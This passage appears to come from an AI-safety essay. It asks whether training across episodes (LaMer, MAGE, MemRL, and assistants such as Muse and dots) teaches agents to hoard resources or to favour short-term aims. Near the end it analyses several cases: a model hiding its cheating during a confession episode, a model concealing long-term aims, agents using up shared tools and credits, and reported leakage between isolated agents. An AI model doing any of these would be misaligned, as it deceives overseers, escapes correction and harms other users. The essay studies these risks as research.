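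This can make it worth losing now to learn something. Suppose a success earns 10 points and an agent gets a second attempt only if the first fails. Playing safe succeeds half the time on each attempt. Exploring succeeds only 40% of the time on the first, but if it fails, what the agent has learned gives it an 80% chance on the second. Ordinary training favours playing safe on the first attempt because it earns an average of 5 points, compared with 4 for exploring. With γ = 0.6, the cross-episode return is 5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 6.5 for playing safe and 4 + 0.6 × 4.8 = 6.88 for exploring. Exploring has the higher return whenever γ is above about 0.43.

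The researchers compared LaMer with the best of several ordinary training methods, using the same number of attempts in each training update. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, Minesweeper is a puzzle about uncovering a grid without hitting a mine, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Task | Success on first attempt, ordinary training | Success on first attempt, LaMer | Success within three attempts, ordinary training | Success within three attempts, LaMer |
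|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

Within three attempts, LaMer gained 11.8 points in Sokoban, 13.9 in WebShop and 19.3 in Minesweeper. In Minesweeper and WebShop, it did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. So the agents gave up some early reward to accumulate something.

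Agents could carry only information from one attempt to the next, because every attempt restarted from the same position. Reflections were the most useful part of that information, and agents that kept only their reflections did slightly better than agents that also kept the full record of each attempt. Training credited each reflection with the reward from the next attempt, so it directly reinforced writing useful reflections.

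The ordinary agents in the table had no notes. When the researchers gave them notes after training, their success within three attempts rose by 3.8 points in Sokoban and 5.3 in Minesweeper but fell by 1.2 in WebShop. LaMer stayed well ahead in all three. Its agents had both practised with notes and received credit for them, so this comparison can't separate the effects of practice and credit as clearly as the experiment with files does.

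The habit of exploring also carried over to new tasks. In a text game about household chores, the researchers trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer's agents succeeded at 81.0% of the chores that involved cooling an object, against 58.1% for ordinary training, and at 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, against 36.0%. An agent can evidently learn to gather information in general, not only in the tasks where it was rewarded for doing so. But information was still useful in the new chores, so this isn't evidence of a desire for it.

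The formula would also apply to money, if the agent could keep it after a restart. If a saved coin raised the next attempt's reward by 1 point, it would add 0.6 to the return of the action that saved it. Training would then reward saving money as directly as it rewards writing good notes.

Even so, the reset is only delayed until after the third attempt, when the notes are erased too and nothing the agent stored during that attempt can earn it more reward. The three attempts would count as one longer episode under Redwood Research's definition of an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. Allowing more attempts wouldn't extend the incentive very far, because with a discount factor (γ) of 0.6, reward ten attempts later counts for only 0.6% of its value.

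*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shifts the emphasis further towards the end by rewarding each attempt for its improvement on the one before. An agent that scores 0, then 0.4, then 1 receives rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1. Before any discount, the total always equals the last score, so a poor start doesn't reduce it. In Sokoban, the trained agent's success rate rose from 40.6% at first to 77.3% with further attempts.

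Their agents also played noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker against several kinds of opponent. Nobody told an agent which kind it was facing, so it had to work this out from earlier games and adjust. It again kept information, this time about another player. The opponents followed fixed strategies, so an agent couldn't gain anything by building a reputation with them. Opponents that remembered past games could change that. A poker player who is caught bluffing early may win more later, because the others become more willing to call when the player bets on a strong hand. A cross-episode return would credit the early bluff with those later winnings.

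### Assistants that keep things but don't learn from them

The agents that retain the most between tasks are those that companies have already released. Meta (2026) describes its personal agent, Muse, as running on its own computer in the cloud and storing the user's data and the credentials for connected services there. Muse remembers details that the user mentioned once, keeps working after they close the app, and can buy things with a one-time card. OpenAI's equivalent agents, called dots, each have their own computer and work across the apps that the user connects (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists uses such as spotting an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for new leads as a user's small business grows.

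The holdings in these cases are real and can last for years, but they mostly belong to the user, and the companies limit what the agent can do with them. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and a separate program called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse does on the internet. The agent's own holdings are mainly notes and permissions. Permissions are perhaps the nearest thing it has to rank, because a user who has been happy with an assistant for six months may let it do more without asking.

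If the weights are fixed, however, none of this reinforces any behavior. Suppose an assistant writes a note in October that saves its user $300 in December. The note makes the assistant more useful but no more inclined to write others like it. A model that already wanted lasting resources would have far more opportunity to gather them in this setting than in training, but the setting wouldn't have given it that desire.

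Notes can still change how an assistant behaves. If they record that a user likes to keep a large cash reserve, an assistant that reads them will probably give more cautious advice. ChatGPT used to save a memory only after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI has since added a process it calls dreaming, which reviews past chats in the background and updates what ChatGPT remembers.

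Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, built a system that learns from reward in this way while the model's weights stay fixed. After each task, it stores a summary of what the agent did, along with a score for how useful that memory is. When a new task arrives, the system looks for memories of similar tasks and favours those with higher scores. It then updates the score of each memory it used:

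new score = old score + α(r − old score)

where r is the reward for the task and α sets how fast the score changes. With α at 0.1, a memory with a score of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a success worth 1. Across four sets of tasks, the system solved 3.8 percentage points more than the best earlier method, on average.

Later reward changes a memory's score here, but it doesn't reinforce the decision to store the memory, because the system summarises every task automatically and the agent never has to choose between working and taking notes. An agent could still pick up acquisitive habits. If the entry "bought extra stock early" keeps leading to success, its score rises and the agent sees it more often. But somebody could remove the habit by deleting the entry, which isn't possible with a desire that training has spread across billions of weights.

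Records of an assistant's work can also be used for training. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta can train its models on Muse users' queries by default, though users can opt out. In September, Meta said it would add a version later in the year that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. Meta couldn't read those records, so it presumably couldn't train on them.

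How developers score the returned records determines whether training on them would reward saving. Suppose an assistant advises its user in March to set aside $2,000, and in June the user spends the money on stock that sells well. If developers score each conversation separately, the advice gets only the rating the user gave it in March. It gets credit for the June sales only if developers link the two records. Developers could instead skip the scoring and train a new model to imitate the assistants whose users did best. That model would copy the saving along with everything else, even though developers had never rewarded it.

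### Learning while in use

An assistant whose weights changed as it worked would be much closer to a person. It would also fit Silver and Sutton's proposal that agents learn from long streams of experience, with rewards based on results in the world rather than a person's prior judgement of each action.

The assistants of late 2026 have the long stream, and they adapt to their users. OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes dots as learning continuously from feedback and picking up a user's preferences and standards over time. An assistant can do that with notes alone, so the description doesn't imply that its weights change. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the weights alone: updating them is expensive, and new training can make a model lose abilities it had before. Sending records back to train a later model is another way to learn from experience, but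 with a delay.

If developers updated the weights continuously, holdings might never reset, but it would still matter how far back training assigns credit for a reward. Suppose an assistant saves money today and this brings a reward in 90 days. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 per day, saving gets about 40% of the credit. With a γ of 0.9, it gets less than a ten-thousandth. If developers score each day separately, it gets none, although an outer loop that kept the versions with the best yearly results could still favour saving.

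If an assistant's training included a learned prediction of future reward, and that prediction continued past the end of each day, the assistant could come to value a bank balance much as the monkeys came to value tokens. GRPO makes no such prediction, so a model trained with it on separately scored days would benefit each day from the previous day's savings without becoming any more likely to save.

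Learning from real use would also ease the shortage of scores on year-long tasks. An assistant with a million users would produce a million results a year. That would be enough to detect a small advantage from saving, which could easily go unnoticed in results from a thousand companies.

### Contact between episodes can favour short-term aims

When developers score each episode separately, letting an agent pass more on to later episodes can train it to care less about the future.

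Suppose a coding agent has 30 turns to fix a bug and a 60% chance of success. It could spend three of those turns writing a guide for the next agent to work on the same program. Writing the guide would lower its own chance to 55% and raise the next agent's from 60% to 80%, so the two agents together could expect 1.35 successes instead of 1.2. But training rewards the first agent only for its own success, so it discourages writing the guide.

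If a reset wiped the machine after every bug, the guide would never reach anyone, and a model that cared about later episodes would lose reward only if it wasted turns trying to help them. When episodes can affect one another, such a model keeps getting chances to give up reward in the current episode to increase reward in later ones, and each time it does, training weakens its concern for later episodes.

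Ordinary development methods could create many such chances. Several copies of a model may work on different parts of one program and receive separate scores, because separate scores show more clearly which actions helped. A copy that stops to help another then loses reward. Developers can also train a model to confess by asking it, in a separate episode after a task, how it did the task and rewarding an honest answer. If the model cheated and seeks high scores in future tasks, it has a reason to hide the trick so that the developers don't block it, even though hiding it lowers the score for the confession. A model that seeks only a high score in the current episode admits the cheating.

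Episodes can also affect one another unintentionally. In August 2026, METR reported that agents meant to be isolated from one another had been sharing information. More may therefore survive a reset than the developers think, so the design of a training environment isn't enough on its own to support step 2 of the objection.

Even under this pressure, a model that understands its training could keep longer-term aims and hide them, like the coin collector that refuses later coins. The pressure also discourages saving for others but not taking what others have saved, so it could make a model less thrifty and more grasping. An agent that starts work on a machine full of tools, credits and computing time can raise its own score by using them up, and loses nothing by leaving the machine empty.

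Developers who want agents to write good guides have to reward them for it, either by having someone approve each guide or by giving all the agents on a project a shared score. With a shared score, the guide in the example is worth writing, and so is anything else that helps a later agent before the project ends. That could include money in a common budget or a good reputation with the project's customers.
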